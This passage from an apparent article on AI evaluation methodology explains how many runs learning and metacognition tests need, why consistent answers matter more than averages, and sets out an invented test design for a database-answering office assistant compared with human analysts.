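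A system may do well or badly on a task because of how the tester presents it, so Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each ability, such as multiple-choice and open questions, or text and images. A metacognition test can use the same questions in different formats, asking for a confidence rating in one version and letting the system withdraw or delegate its answer in another. In a learning test, a new format usually requires a whole new environment. If a system learns equally well from a database, a game and a set of spoken instructions, that is much stronger evidence of a general ability than forty more database questions could provide.

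### How many runs does a result need?

Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty in a score: poor tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended ability, and random variation in a system's answers. Repeating a test reduces only the uncertainty from random variation.

The number of observations needed depends on how much they vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Let s be the standard deviation of a single observation and δ the difference between the two conditions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the tester needs approximately:

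Observations per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. If each observation is a pass or a fail and the pass rate is near 50 per cent, s is about 50 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points then takes 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 390 observations per condition.

An ordinary benchmark can count each question asked in an empty context as one observation, but in a learning test the answers within a run depend on one another. A system that misreads the price column at question 3 may get every later question about prices wrong, while a system that happens to look at the right table early may do well from then on. Ten runs of forty questions therefore produce 400 answers but only ten independent results, one per run.

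Fewer than 390 runs may be enough, because an average over forty questions usually varies less than a single pass or fail. The table gives the number of runs per condition needed to detect a 10-point difference:

| Standard deviation of run scores | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 50 points (each run simply passes or fails) | about 390 |
| 20 points | 63 |
| 10 points | 16 |

The tester has to estimate the standard deviation from trial runs. Asawa and colleagues mostly used five runs per task. If run scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, five runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The true threshold is slightly higher, because the formula understates it for samples that small.

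Four hundred runs on a single database show only whether a system would get the same result on that database again. They can't rule out that the database's quirks happened to suit the system. To claim that the system learns databases in general, the tester needs many databases, each counted as one observation.

Metacognition tests can treat separate questions as independent, but some of their measures use only the wrong answers. Suppose two models each withdraw about half of their wrong answers. To detect a 10-point difference between their withdrawal rates, a tester needs about 390 wrong answers from each model. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time produces that many in 1,560 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got two of 88 items wrong in one task of Cacioli's battery, would need to answer about 17,000 such items. It usually takes less work to make the questions harder than to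 add enough of them.

### One success and reliable success

Repeated runs also show how consistently a model answers, which an average hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, November 2026) introduced a DeepMind benchmark of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions reliably. It repeats and varies the prompts, and a model does well only if it keeps getting them right.

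In an invented example of the difference this makes, two models attempt each of 100 prompts ten times. Model A always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong. Model B has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each attempt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Prompts right at least once | 90 | 100 |
| Prompts right all ten times | 90 | about 35 |

If testers gave credit for one success in ten attempts, B would look perfect, but a user would probably prefer A because its failures are predictable. Repeating a prompt word for word measures random variation. Rewording it tests whether the model depends on a particular phrasing, which it may do even if it answers the repeated prompt consistently.

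The exam tests neither learning nor metacognition, but the same distinction applies to both. In nine runs out of ten, an assistant might learn how a company stores its prices, which gives it a good average gain. But a company installs the assistant only once, and if it gets the tenth case, the assistant may get prices wrong for months. Testers should report how often a system learns enough to be useful as well as how much it learns on average. They can also vary the lesson, for example by wording a correction differently or hiding the same rule under another column name.

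Repeating a learning run takes far more resources than repeating a prompt, and the tester has to erase the system's memory before each repeat. Otherwise the system could appear consistent only because it looked up its previous answer.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that DeepMind is also seeking harder material through a three-week hackathon alongside the launch, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Choosing tasks because current models fail them keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but the scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail on everyday questions.

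### An illustration: one test of both abilities

The following specification is invented, to show how the requirements could fit together. It tests an office assistant that answers questions about company databases.

For the test environment, a program generates 60 databases, each with its own hidden conventions, such as the units for prices or which customers the firm counts as active. Each database comes with 40 questions of similar difficulty, and the assistant sees the correct answer after each question. After question 20, an unannounced migration changes a third of the conventions. Half of the remaining questions depend on a changed convention.

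**Forecast and choice.** Before each question, the assistant states the probability that it will answer correctly. It then answers and decides whether to submit the answer or pass the question to a colleague. A submitted answer earns a point if it is right and loses a point if it is wrong, and passing scores zero, so the assistant should submit whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. The assistant answers even when it passes, so the tester can check those answers too.

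The assistant works through each database three times, once with its full experience of that database, once with only the experience of another database, and once with a reset before every question. An auditor confirms that each run starts from the right saved state. The tester compares the conditions on the same database, so differences in difficulty between databases cancel out and the factor of 2 in the sample-size formula disappears. If the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 20 points across databases, 60 databases are enough to detect an average difference of about 7 points. The tester repeats the runs on ten databases four more times to measure chance variation.

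A second model of similar ability sees everything the assistant had in its context before each question, including its notes and past results, and predicts whether the assistant will be right. The two models then swap roles.

The human sample is 120 analysts who know SQL and have their usual work tools. The tester can't erase what a person has learned, so 60 analysts work through one database each, while the other 60 answer one question about each of 40 different databases. The second group gets used to the format but can't learn much about any one database, as in the assistant's runs with irrelevant experience. The difference between the groups gives people's average gain, not each analyst's, so the tester can compare the assistant with that average but can't give it a percentile for learning.

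The tester writes down in advance which results would count against each claim:

| Claim about the assistant | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| It learns about the database | It does no better with relevant experience than with irrelevant experience |
| It adapts to change | In the last ten questions, it still does worse on changed conventions with its experience than after a reset |
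| It keeps what is still true | Its advantage on unchanged conventions disappears after the migration |
| It can tell when it will be wrong | Its forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance |
| It monitors its own learning | Its forecasts stay the same while its accuracy rises, or stay high after the migration while its accuracy falls |
| Its forecasts draw on private knowledge of itself | The second model predicts its success equally well |
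| It acts on its forecasts | It passes on questions it expects to get right as often as on those it expects to get wrong |
| It learns as much as an analyst | Its gain over irrelevant experience is smaller than the analysts' average gain |
| It learns reliably | In repeated runs on the same database, its gain often disappears |

To conclude that a system did "no better", a tester needs to set a margin beforehand. The tester might decide that 10 points is the smallest gain worth having, and reject the claim only if the data rule out a gain that large. If the best estimate of the gain is zero but the data are also compatible with a gain of 15 points, the test is inconclusive.

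The forecasts could also affect what they measure, since an assistant that has to predict its success may look at the question more carefully. Running some of the databases without forecasts would show whether this happens. Forecasting might also improve the assistant's learning, which would be useful to know but would make the comparison with analysts unfair unless the analysts made forecasts too.

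Each assistant would answer 12,000 questions. The leading system in Continual Learning Bench cost about 10 cents per problem, so running each assistant might cost around $1,200. Human labor would cost far more. If each review took about two hours, as it did for that benchmark, having two experts review every database would take about 240 hours before the first analyst started work.
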